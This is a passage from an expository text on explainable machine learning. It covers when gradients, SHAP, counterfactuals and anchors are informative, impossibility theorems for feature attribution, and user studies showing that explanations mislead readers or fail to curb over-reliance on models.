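A trust region also holds for only one version of the model. If a retrained model computes 1.2 · x1 · x2, its output at (2, 1) is 2.4, while the old explanation still gives 2. The error of 0.4 exceeds the limit even at the case being explained, so the old region no longer holds. Chen and colleagues measured such changes on a small synthetic model by averaging the overlap in the input region, the selected features and the output range before and after further training. The average overlap was 0.73 after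 cautious retraining and below 0.6 after two stronger forms of retraining.

Unchanged accuracy after an update doesn't show that the old explanations still hold. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proves that a reliable model and a compromised one can perform identically on tests of accuracy and calibration but differ on a test of their explanations. It proposes certifying the conditions under which an explanation stays both faithful and stable, alongside the usual certificate for predictions. A precaution that takes less work is to store the inputs on which each explanation came closest to failing and run them through every new version of the model. If any of them now violates the limit, the analyst needs to search for the region again. Even if none does, the analyst needs fresh samples, because the new model may fail elsewhere.

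## Deciding what an explanation allows one to conclude

Many explanations are given without any range of inputs on which they have been tested. A rejected applicant receives the decision with either a list of numbers or a suggested change, and has to work out what follows for other inputs, such as her own record next year. What she can conclude depends on which models could have produced the same decision and explanation.

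*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a definition. The first set contains every model that the reader considers possible, such as all linear formulas or all decision trees, and that gives the observed output for the case. The second set contains only the models in the first that would also have produced the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the second set is less complex than the first.

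Their measure of complexity is Rademacher complexity, which *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes as the ability of a set of functions to fit random labels. To calculate it, one draws n inputs at random and labels each 1 or −1 by a coin toss. One then multiplies each output of a model by the input's label, averages the products, and finds the model in the set with the highest average. The Rademacher complexity is the mean of this highest average over all possible draws of inputs and labels. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set with one model has a complexity of 0, because the random signs of the labels make its products average to 0 over all draws. A set that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1. A set with two models, one that always returns 1 and one that always returns −1, has a complexity of 0.5 on two inputs, because the highest average is 1 when the two labels agree and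 0 when they differ, and each happens half the time.

An explanation that only repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but does not narrow the set of possible models. Neither does a plausible story that a provider invents without looking at the model. A gradient of zero for a small decision tree is only slightly better. A tree's output is constant between its thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and observing a zero rules out only the trees with a threshold exactly at the case being explained. The remaining trees fit random labels as well as before, so the gradient is uninformative.

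### What a gradient allows

Suppose a reader knows only that the product score at (2, 1) is 2 and that its gradient there is (1, 2). If she also knows that the model is linear, she can write down the whole model, x1 + 2 · x2 − 2. If the model could be any differentiable function, she knows nothing certain about any other input. For example, the formula

x1 · x2 + c · [(x1 − 2)² + (x2 − 1)²]

has the same output and gradient at (2, 1) whatever the value of c, because the added term and its slopes are zero there. At (2.1, 1.1), where the linear explanation gives 2.30, this formula gives 2.31 if c is 0, 4.31 if c is 100 and 0.31 if c is −100. A suitable c produces any other value.

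Günther and colleagues prove the general result in a similar way. They take the model that best fits the random labels and bend it near the case being explained until it has the required gradient there. The bend can be small enough to avoid all the labelled inputs, so the new model fits them just as well. Gradients are therefore uninformative about differentiable functions in general, and about polynomials of unlimited degree. The same is true of functions that follow a straight line with tiny, steep wiggles, because the gradient may reflect a wiggle instead of the trend. Limiting the model's steepness is not enough, because a gentle slope can still reverse just beyond the case.

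The gradient becomes informative if the model's curvature, the rate at which its slopes change, is limited as well. The gradient of the product score is (x2, x1), so it changes by exactly as much as the input moves, and the curvature is at most 1. Suppose the lender discloses this limit together with the gradient. At a distance t from the case, the slope in any direction then differs from the explanation's slope by at most t. Adding up these differences from 0 to r gives a maximum error of

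r² / 2.

An error limit of 0.25 therefore holds up to a distance of √0.5, or about 0.71. The limit on curvature also rules out every version of the formula above in which c is not 0. (With c = 100, the curvature is 201.)

This bound cannot be improved for the product score, because the error is exactly 0.25 at the input (2.5, 1.5), which is about 0.71 from the case. The box-shaped trust region found earlier, with a half-width of 0.5, fits inside the circle with its corners touching the edge, and the circle has 57% more area. If the disclosed limit is true, the calculation leaves no chance of a missed violation, unlike a certificate based on sampling. That chance returns if the provider estimates the limit from sampled inputs.

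If the curvature limit is β and the tolerated error is e, the gradient is guaranteed to predict the model's output within that error over a distance of √(2e / β). With e = 0.25, raising β from 1 to 100 reduces this distance from 0.71 to 0.07. Under the theorem, the gradient counts as informative in both cases, and Günther and colleagues do not specify how small β must be for an explanation to be useful. An analyst can compare the distance with the size of the changes that people are likely to make to the input.

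Günther and colleagues show that a gradient is informative even if the provider attests that gradients change slowly only within a stated radius of the case, as long as the model's steepness is limited everywhere. Decision trees and random forests need a different kind of assurance because their outputs jump at each threshold.

### Counterfactuals, SHAP and anchors

A counterfactual explanation is an input that is close to the case being explained but gets a different decision from the model. The model in the anchors example flags a case when the product of its two inputs is at least 1. It flags (2, 1) but not (2, 0.4), whose product is 0.8, so (2, 0.4) is a counterfactual for (2, 1). A reader cannot infer from this alone that (2, 0.3) is also unflagged, although it is.

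*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that tells a rejected applicant to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. This counterfactual explanation doesn't guarantee that an even higher balance would also work, or that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, though she would probably assume both.

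She could conclude much more if the counterfactual were guaranteed to be the nearest one. The nearest unflagged inputs to (2, 1) are next to the point (1.87, 0.54), about 0.48 away, so she would know that the model flags every input closer than that. Such a guarantee is informative even if the model could be any continuous function or any decision tree. But software usually searches for a close counterfactual without guaranteeing that no other is closer.

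An ordinary counterfactual becomes informative if the reader knows its score and the model is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the model's output changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. For the product score, with x1 from 0 to 4 and x2 from 0 to 3, that amount is 5. The score at (2, 0.4) is 0.2 below the threshold, so every input less than 0.2/5 = 0.04 away is also unflagged.

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, even though, unlike a gradient, it uses outputs far from the case. Interventional SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the case. A deep tree can fit any finite set of other inputs in cells too small to affect that average or those outputs. The result holds even for a sum of one-feature trees, for which SHAP correctly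 gives each term's difference from its average. From the SHAP values of such a model, a 32-year-old applicant would learn how much being 32 contributed, but not how much being 33 would contribute.

An anchor with a precision of 100% is informative about any tree, provided it covers a positive share of the population, because it fixes the model's decision throughout a region. If the precision is lower, the exceptions could be anywhere in that region, and the anchor is informative only if the tree's depth is limited.

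| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Becomes informative with |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | Limits on steepness and curvature |
| Counterfactual from a search | Any continuous function or decision tree | A limit on tree depth, or Lipschitz continuity and the counterfactual's score |
| Nearest counterfactual | Neither of these | Nothing further |
| SHAP | Any decision tree | A limit on tree depth |
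| Anchor, precision below 100% | Any decision tree | A limit on tree depth |
| Anchor, precision of 100% | Not decision trees | Nothing further |

The 2025 paper's original title was *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. The new title is more accurate because nearest counterfactuals and perfect anchors are informative about complex functions too.

Anchors and SHAP attributions can be "uninformative" in this sense and still support conclusions about averages, though not about a particular other applicant. Rademacher complexity is calculated by choosing the best-fitting model after drawing the inputs, so an anchor's rare exceptions can always fall on exactly those inputs. But if an anchor has a precision of 99.4%, a new applicant drawn at random from those who satisfy the rule still has a 99.4% chance of being flagged. Subtracting a case's SHAP attributions from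 the model's output for that case gives the model's average output.

### Whether a change would move the output

Applicants often want to know whether changing a feature would raise or lower the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in a journal in 2024, prove that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot guarantee a better answer than guessing. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

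- It is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the output for the case minus the average output over the baseline.
- It is linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of one-feature terms, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own term were the whole model.

A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose the case is x = 5 and the baseline is x = 0. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at x = 5 minus the output at x = 0. All three models below return 5 at both points, so the feature's attribution is 0 in each.

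| Output below x = 2.5 | Output from x = 2.5 | Attribution at x = 5 | Effect of raising x slightly from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 − x | x | 0 | Output rises |
| 5 + x | 10 − x | 0 | Output falls |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | None |

The general proof works the same way. It holds the model's behaviour near the case fixed, whatever that behaviour is, and adjusts the model further away, where part of the baseline lies, until the attribution reaches any chosen value. The linear property extends the argument to several features, because when a model uses only one of them, that feature must receive the same attribution as in the one-feature example.

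Somebody who sees only the attribution has to treat the rising and falling models alike. If she answers "rising" with probability p, she is right about the rising model with probability p and about the falling model with probability 1 − p. These two probabilities add up to 1 whatever rule she follows, just as they would if she tossed a coin.

The theorem assumes that the possible models include enough piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks do. It does not apply to linear models, but it still holds if the model's steepness is limited. The failure it describes can occur right around the case being explained, whereas Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem guarantees only that there is some neighbourhood where the explanation is poor. For any particular differentiable model, the gradient gives the correct slope for small enough changes, but how small depends on the model's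 curvature.

Bilodeau and colleagues give a medical example of the mistaken inference. Liu and colleagues (2021) concluded from Shapley values near zero that some eligibility criteria for cancer trials had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. The three models above show that a zero attribution is not enough to support that conclusion. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) also describes models in which SHAP gives zero to a relevant feature, and shows that continuous models can have the same problem. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, find that local Shapley values and LIME do not reliably identify locally important features, even when the calculations are exact and the features are independent.

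Such errors can be common even among simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues consider curves of the form a · xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose n is 2, the input being explained is x = 1, and the baseline has an average of 0 and an average square of 0.75. The slope is then 2a − 1 and the attribution is a/4 − 1, so they have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time. Their result puts the share between 25% and 50% for curves of this family, but the share depends on the baseline. If the baseline in this example is instead the single value 0.8, the signs differ only 2% of the time.

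### Do the theorems describe trained models?

These theorems concern what a model could do, and training may not produce the awkward functions used in the proofs. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that structure in the training data or the learning algorithm might make attributions more reliable in practice. They tested this by training ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range in either direction and recorded the output.

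They then used the attributions to predict whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it, and to pick out the features to which the output was unusually sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, possibly because the networks had learned fairly simple functions there. On the images, all the methods were close to guessing.

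The results on tabular data are strong evidence against using SHAP to predict the effect of small changes. They do not show that SHAP fails at its own task, which is to divide the difference between a prediction and the baseline among the features. The image results are weaker evidence because each feature was a single pixel, and few people use a saliency map to predict the effect of changing one pixel.

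Some trained models do behave well, and Günther and colleagues (2026) cite work showing that image classifiers can be highly accurate and still have low curvature. But they point out that the person who receives an explanation usually cannot tell whether her lender uses such a model. They illustrate this with a random forest, a common type of model for tabular data. According to its counterfactual explanation, the applicant would be accepted if she worked more hours, but working even more than recommended would get her rejected again.

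The reply about trained models is therefore a reasonable prediction, but it does not replace evidence about the model in question. A provider that believes its model is smooth can measure or enforce that smoothness and disclose the result. More explanations of the same kind would not replace that evidence. Günther and colleagues report that their negative results hold for any fixed number of explanations, even if the provider is honest and calculates each one exactly.

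### Asking the model directly

Someone with access to the model can often query it directly instead of using an attribution. If an applicant wants to know whether $5,000 more income would change the decision, with everything else the same, the lender can enter the new income and check the result. For the product score, raising x1 by 1 changes the input from (2, 1) to (3, 1) and raises the score from 2 to 3.

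Answering a question about a whole range of changes takes more queries and an assumption about the model. Suppose the output cannot change by more than 1 per unit change in a feature, and an auditor wants to know whether raising that feature by up to 0.05 has no effect or moves the output by at least 0.01 somewhere in the range. If the output does move that much at some point, it must also differ from its starting value at every input in the range less than 0.01 away. Five queries at intervals of 0.01 are therefore enough to detect the effect.

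Bilodeau and colleagues use random queries, which detect an effect with a known probability rather than with certainty. Their example is a watermark that covers ten pixels of an X-ray. They estimate that roughly 20,000 queries would detect an effect of this size more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together, so this approach becomes impractical for large parts of an image.

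Direct querying also requires someone to define the question first, and an attribution can help with that. In the newsgroup example, LIME highlighted the word "Posting", which few analysts would have thought to check. Removing the word from a sample of posts and rerunning the classifier would then show how often its predictions depend on that word.

### From the model to the world

Scientists often explain a model to learn about the thing it predicts. A researcher who has trained a network to detect a disease may want to treat the features it uses as signs of that disease. As Oh and Jin argue, neither the model's accuracy nor the explanation's faithfulness justifies this step, because neither tests whether the model reaches its outputs in the way the disease produces its symptoms.

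A 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues examined networks that detected a viral respiratory infection in chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted the edges of the images and the markers that indicate the left or right side of the body. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, which confirmed that the networks used the markers. The markers were useful for prediction because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps were faithful, but recognizing that the markers were not signs of disease required knowledge of radiology and of how the researchers had collected the images.

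Testing a model at new hospitals would not expose a misleading feature that accompanies the disease everywhere. Oh and Jin suggest patient positioning as a possible example. If sick patients always lie differently from healthy ones, a model that uses position makes the same predictions for every available patient as a model that uses signs of disease, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. A researcher would have to alter an image to show disease without changing the position, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Either test requires prior knowledge about patients that the model and its explanation do not supply.

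The problem remains even if the model is right about every possible input. The product score has another exact formula,

x1 · x2 = [(x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²] / 4.

One program could multiply two features, while another subtracts the square of their difference from the square of their sum and divides by four. The two programs always give the same output, so testing their outputs cannot distinguish them, but faithful explanations of their internal steps would differ. Even if both programs predicted real outcomes perfectly, that would not show which of them, if either, resembles the process that generates those outcomes.

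Oh and Jin argue that a faithful explanation of a model is not enough to conclude how a phenomenon actually works. They accept that it can suggest how the phenomenon might work, but only with outside support, such as an established theory, evidence from similar systems or an experiment that could test the suggestion. If a researcher builds causal assumptions into the model before training it, the explanation may describe part of the real mechanism, but the researcher assumed that part and did not learn it from the explanation.

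Correlated features make rankings from a single model especially weak evidence. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two features are highly correlated and play symmetric roles, different models of nearly the best possible accuracy must rank them in opposite orders. Two biologists studying the same disease might therefore train equally good models that rank different genes first. Both genes would be reasonable to test in the laboratory, but neither ranking would show which one causes the disease.

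A researcher who replaces the black box with an interpretable model no longer needs to ask whether an explanation matches the model. She still needs outside evidence before she treats the model's coefficients as causal effects because, as Oh argues, an interpretable model is itself a simplification of the world.

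## How readers misread explanations

An explanation that is correct about the model can still mislead readers. They may treat an association as a cause, or apply an explanation of one prediction to other people. They may also accept a plausible explanation as proof that the model is sound, or feel that they understand a model whose decisions they can't predict. Most of the experiments concern the last two errors, misplaced trust and overconfidence. There is less evidence on how often readers make the first two.

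### Treating an association as a cause

The question "why did the system deny me credit" is about a model, whereas "why am I not credit-worthy" is about the applicant's finances. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* and warn that even data scientists experienced in causal inference have trouble with it. For example, a model may use an applicant's postcode because people in some postcodes default more often. The postcode then helps to cause her rejection, but moving house would not make it easier for her to repay a loan.

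Sarpong and Commey list three statements that have appeared in published applied papers:

- a feature caused the prediction;
- increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution;
- one feature is more important than another for the underlying phenomenon.

They argue that no standard attribution method supports any of these statements without strong assumptions about how the data were generated. The statement about units fails for the product score at (2, 1), where x2 has a Shapley value of 1 but increasing x2 by one unit raises the score by 2.

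Their condition is stricter than necessary for the two statements about the prediction, because anyone who can query the model can check those directly. The statement about the phenomenon does require such assumptions. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Janzing and colleagues in which some attributions have a causal meaning if the model fairly approximates the average outcome for each input and the user has correctly specified which variables affect which.

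Ordinary users make the same mistake when they plan what to do. In the user study for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for non-experts, participants viewed bar charts of feature attributions. Some assumed that the bars showed causes, or that the features were independent. One participant, who was considering how to improve her health, said that "you could target the biggest factors". But the biggest factor may be something she can't change, such as her age, or a symptom whose treatment wouldn't affect the disease. The study doesn't give a rate for these misreadings, only "some participants", so we can't tell how common they are.

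*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) argues that feature explanations invite a causal reading because they have the form of causal statements. In its example, an algorithm assesses jobseekers' risk of long-term unemployment, and the explanation for one jobseeker lists "56+" among the features that raised her assessed risk. Her age did affect the algorithm's output, but an adviser is likely to conclude that being over 55 makes people unemployable. Age might instead stand in for outdated qualifications, in which case a training course could help, or employers might be rejecting older applicants whatever their skills. The adviser would need to know which is true to choose how to help, but the explanation is the same in both cases.

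### Stretching an explanation to other cases

*ExSum* (2022) points out that people often derive a general claim about a model's behaviour from one or a few local explanations. They are much more careful about accuracy, which they measure with a test set and a confusion matrix, a table that counts the model's correct and incorrect predictions for each class. The paper proposes writing each general claim as an explicit rule and measuring the rule's quality.

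The local explanation of the product score at (2, 1) has a slope of 1 for x1 and 2 for x2, so a reader might conclude that a unit of x2 generally matters more to the model than a unit of x1. Stating this conclusion as an explicit rule makes it testable. Each input's slope equals the value of the other input, so the rule holds only where x1 is larger than x2. If inputs are spread evenly over x1 from 0 to 4 and x2 from 0 to 3, that is 62.5% of cases. The rule fails for an applicant at (1, 2), where the slopes are reversed.

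The opposite mistake is to apply a global explanation to an individual. Averaged over all inputs, one more unit of x1 adds 1.5 to the score and one more unit of x2 adds 2. Both averages are correct, but anyone who uses them to advise the other 37.5% of applicants will recommend raising x2 when raising x1 would be more effective.

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) used a questionnaire on a range of local and global explanations and found that readers made both mistakes. They also inferred more about the explained case than the local explanation was meant to convey. Chromik and colleagues had earlier tested only local attributions and also found that readers drew conclusions about the whole model.

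Showing readers global and local explanations together may help. *Best of both worlds* (2021) compared three groups of machine-learning researchers and practitioners working with an image classifier. Average accuracy on the study's questions was 0.69 with no explanation, 0.65 with a global explanation and 0.82 with both kinds. The small drop with a global explanation alone could easily be chance, because its p-value of 0.03 was not corrected for multiple comparisons. The gain from having both remained significant after correction. Participants who had both could see how an individual image differed from the general pattern. Because all the participants worked in machine learning, the result may not carry over to loan applicants or patients.

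### Taking a plausible explanation as proof that the model is sound

Lakkaraju and Bastani also used their bail model, which they had designed to use race and gender, in an experiment on trust. They first asked 47 law students which of the 37 features in the bail records a model should use and which it should leave out. Race and gender topped the list of features to leave out. Prior jail terms and prior failures to appear in court, which the model did not use, topped the list of features to include.

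In the main study, 41 of these students each saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, chosen at random. They then answered yes or no when asked whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Includes race and gender | Includes jail terms and missed court dates | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
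| The model's own rules | 100% | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | 98.9% | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | 97.3% | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation with only the desired features | 98.2% | No | Yes | 88% |

All four groups were judging the same model. Hardly any of the students who saw race and gender in the rules trusted it, while most of the others did. The reasons they gave confirm that their trust depended mainly on whether those two features appeared. It is sensible to reject a model whose explanation names race, but it is a mistake to infer that a model doesn't use race because its explanation leaves it out. Even an explanation with perfect fidelity can't guarantee that the model doesn't use race.

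Each group had only about ten students. Roughly 2 of the 21 students whose explanations included race and gender trusted the model, compared with about 16 of the other 20, and chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large. The exact percentages are much less certain. Lakkaraju and Bastani report that the most misleading explanation made trust 9.8 times as likely, but the 9.1% trust rate used for comparison is probably one student out of eleven, and the ratio would have halved if a second student in that group had trusted the model. The difference between 70% and 88% is about two students, so it is weak evidence that including the desired features increased trust further.

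Before the study, the researchers told every participant that the explanations were correlational, not causal. Most of those whose explanations didn't mention race or gender still trusted the model. Because every group received the warning, the study can't show whether the warning reduced trust. The warning was also hard to apply, because students would have had to work out for themselves that a rule about prior arrests might act as a proxy for race.

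The question may also have encouraged trust, because it described the explanation as the product of "state-of-the-art ML", asked for a decision based on it, and gave no option to say the information was insufficient. A judge or an official buying such a model could ask for more information. But organisations sometimes present an explanation as sufficient, and Martens and colleagues warn that this can create an illusion of accountability in which nobody properly examines the true reasons for a decision. They give the example of a credit explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model doesn't use it, and most applicants would find that reason believable.

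### Feeling that one understands

People overestimate how well they understand familiar objects as well as AI. In experiments by Rozenblit and Keil, participants thought they knew how things like bicycles and zips worked, but became much less confident when they had to explain the mechanisms in detail. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) connects this to a study by Chromik and colleagues, in which participants felt they understood a model after seeing explanations but did poorly when asked to predict its decisions in new cases.

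Studies that only ask people how clear an explanation is will miss this problem. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a survey in which 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM, which produces heatmaps of an image, high ratings for understandability and trust. These ratings don't show whether the clinicians could say what the colours meant.

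Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested what data scientists understood as well as how they felt. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset, a trained model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and charts explaining the model. Six participants used a generalized additive model, which is interpretable, with its own charts. The other five used a more complex model explained with SHAP. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise and asked a question about each.

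| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| For 10% of high earners, the age was replaced with the average age, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| The model was trained on data from 1994 but proposed for use today | 10 of 11 |
| Federal employees appeared under three different category names | 1 of 11 |
| Two features recorded the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were divided into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
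| Twenty misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing. They rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Most participants noticed the old data and the small number of cases, which people can spot with general knowledge of machine learning. They noticed the other four problems, which affected the features shown in the charts, in only 11 of 44 attempts.

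One participant saw the spike in predicted income at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart accurately showed that the model had learned from the altered data that 38-year-olds earn more, but the participant took this as a reason to believe that they do. Another participant ran a statistical test on the dataset, found that it agreed with SHAP about age, and concluded that nothing was wrong. The test and the model had both used the same altered ages, so their agreement could not reveal the fault.

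Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same dataset and models. About half saw the real charts. For the others, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important and vice versa. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so having a chart was not enough to reassure them. But rearranging the charts made no significant difference to people's confidence in the explanations, how many voiced suspicions or how ready they thought the model was for deployment. Overall, about two thirds rated it ready. One person who saw rearranged charts said it "makes actual sense" that a college education, a full-time private-sector job, a spouse and being white were signs of a high income.

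The survey also asked people what each chart's axes represented. For the charts of individual predictions, 5.6% described the score axis accurately and 16.4% gave a partly accurate description. About 23% repeated the axis title, and 55% did not understand it at all. People commonly mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the data's labels. For global charts, only 1.9% gave an accurate description.

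More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, though the researchers had not planned this analysis. People who felt they understood the charts tended to score better on multiple-choice questions about them, with a correlation of 0.49. A manager therefore has reason to take a colleague's doubts about a chart seriously, though confidence does not prove understanding.

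All the participants had charts of some kind, so the study can't show that people would have done better without them. The survey participants also couldn't explore the data themselves, as they could at work. People read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's and found them less tiring, but the participant who accepted the spike at age 38 was using the additive model. This complicates the case for replacing black boxes with interpretable models, because readers of an interpretable model can still accept a plainly visible fault.

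### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Misreading an explanation does the most harm when it leads someone to follow bad advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, defines over-reliance as following an incorrect suggestion and making a wrong decision as a result, and under-reliance as ignoring a correct suggestion and making a wrong decision. An explanation that only makes people agree with the model more often will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

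A study has to include wrong advice to measure over-reliance. Suppose an explanation raises the rate at which people accept a model's yes-or-no diagnosis from 70% to 80%, whether or not the diagnosis is right. Their accuracy would rise from 70% to 80% in a study that used only correct diagnoses, but fall from 30% to 20% in one that used only incorrect diagnoses. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) acknowledges that it used only correct advice, so its favourable result is not evidence about over-reliance.

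*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's acute respiratory failure, using case descriptions that included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They diagnosed two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to receive explanations with the predictions and 231 to receive predictions alone.

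The explanations were heatmaps of the X-ray regions the prediction was based on. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no heatmap | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
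| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Heatmaps reduced the harm from biased predictions by an estimated 2.3 points, but this reduction was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have slightly increased the harm or may have removed more than half of it. Even with heatmaps, clinicians shown biased predictions did much worse than they did without AI.

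The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. Michigan Engineering published an example in which some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, even though the highlighted features were outside the lungs. The misleading explanations in the bail study had hidden the model's fault, but these heatmaps showed it to clinicians who had the medical training to recognise it.

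The explanations' different forms may account for this. The law students who saw a rule containing the word "race" understood at once what was wrong. A clinician looking at a coloured patch over a bone has to work out that the patch may represent age, that the model has used age in place of signs of disease, and that its prediction should therefore count for less. Jabbour similarly said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

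Explanations sometimes add little even when the model is helpful. The 2026 review of medical imaging describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with AI predictions, and then with predictions and saliency maps. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the maps, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Because the conditions came one after another, even that small gain may partly reflect practice. This study was one of only eight in the review (15.7%) rated as having a low risk of bias. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, likewise found that attributions gave people only marginal help with a decision task and sometimes led to worse decisions.

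Other experiments have had better results, and two papers on AI-assisted writing summarise how they differed. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) concludes that explanations alone do not reduce over-reliance and can increase it by raising trust. Explanations have helped when people had to engage with them actively, had an outside incentive to be right, or when using the explanation seemed easier than doing the task. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) interprets the same research as a trade-off between effort and benefit, in which an explanation prevents blind acceptance only if it makes checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

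An explanation can make a user more or less likely to check a model's advice. Suppose a model is wrong in one case out of ten, an undetected error adds 30 minutes of work, and a check takes 5 minutes and always finds the error. Checking saves 0.1 × 30 = 3 minutes on average, which is less than the check takes, so a user who wants to save time will accept the advice unchecked. An explanation that shortens the check to 2 minutes makes it worthwhile. The 5-minute check also becomes worthwhile if an employer doubles the extra work that follows an undetected error, since checking then saves 6 minutes on average. But if the explanation also leads the user to believe that the model is wrong only once in twenty cases, she will expect a check to save just 1.5 minutes and will skip it even if it takes only 2.

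*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, distinguishes between helping people understand a system's reliability and encouraging them to consider the evidence for themselves. An explanation can do the second if it gives readers something they can verify, such as a passage they can compare with the claim. The heatmaps in the clinical study gave clinicians nothing similar to check. A clinician who distrusted the coloured patch still had to diagnose the patient from the symptoms, laboratory results and X-ray, as she would have done without the model.

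## Telling users where an explanation holds

A provider can prevent some misreadings by attaching a short notice to each explanation. The notice should cover:

- the question the explanation answers, such as how one applicant's score responds to small changes in her record;
- the inputs it covers, described so that a reader can tell whether a new case is among them;
- how closely it matched the model on those inputs, including the largest error and how the analyst looked for it;
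- its known failures;
- what readers should not infer from it, such as a cause in the world or a rule for other people.

A provider can write the question and the warnings once for each explanation method. The covered inputs, errors and failures differ between explanations, so somebody has to measure them each time. Providers can present the results in several ways, a few of which researchers have tested on people.

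### Rules with conditions of application

An anchor is a rule that states when it applies. If the rule is that a sentence with "not" and "bad" gets a positive rating, a reader knows that it doesn't cover a sentence without "bad". A LIME explanation of a sentence with both words may give "not" a positive weight without indicating where that weight applies, so a reader could wrongly assume that "not" also has a positive effect in "not good".

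Ribeiro and colleagues tested this difference on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students predicted a model's outputs for new cases, first without explanations and then after seeing one or two explanations, either anchors or LIME. The researchers asked them to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. Two tasks used tables of data about people, and two used a system that answers questions about a photograph. The table gives the results after one explanation.

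| Task | Correct when confident: none | LIME | Anchor | Cases attempted: none | LIME | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8% | 68.3% | 100% | 79.6% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Rearrest | 83.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 63.5% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| First photograph | 61.5% | 57.5% | 93.0% | 39.8% | 71.5% | 31.9% |
| Second photograph | 68.4% | 76.3% | 98.9% | 30.8% | 54.2% | 27.3% |

On the income task, students with a LIME explanation got roughly 61 of every 100 cases right and 28 wrong, and left 11 unanswered. Students with an anchor got 43 right and none wrong, and left 57 unanswered. They got fewer cases right but knew when not to predict, which is preferable if a wrong prediction does much more harm than a missing one. They also took less than half as long per prediction.

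The advantage of anchors varied with the task and the number of explanations. On the rearrest task, students with one LIME explanation were as precise as those with one anchor and attempted more than twice as many cases. After a second explanation, their precision fell to 72.9%, compared with 95.8% for students with anchors. On the income task, students with two LIME explanations were slightly more precise than those with two anchors, at 89.9% compared with 87.4%.

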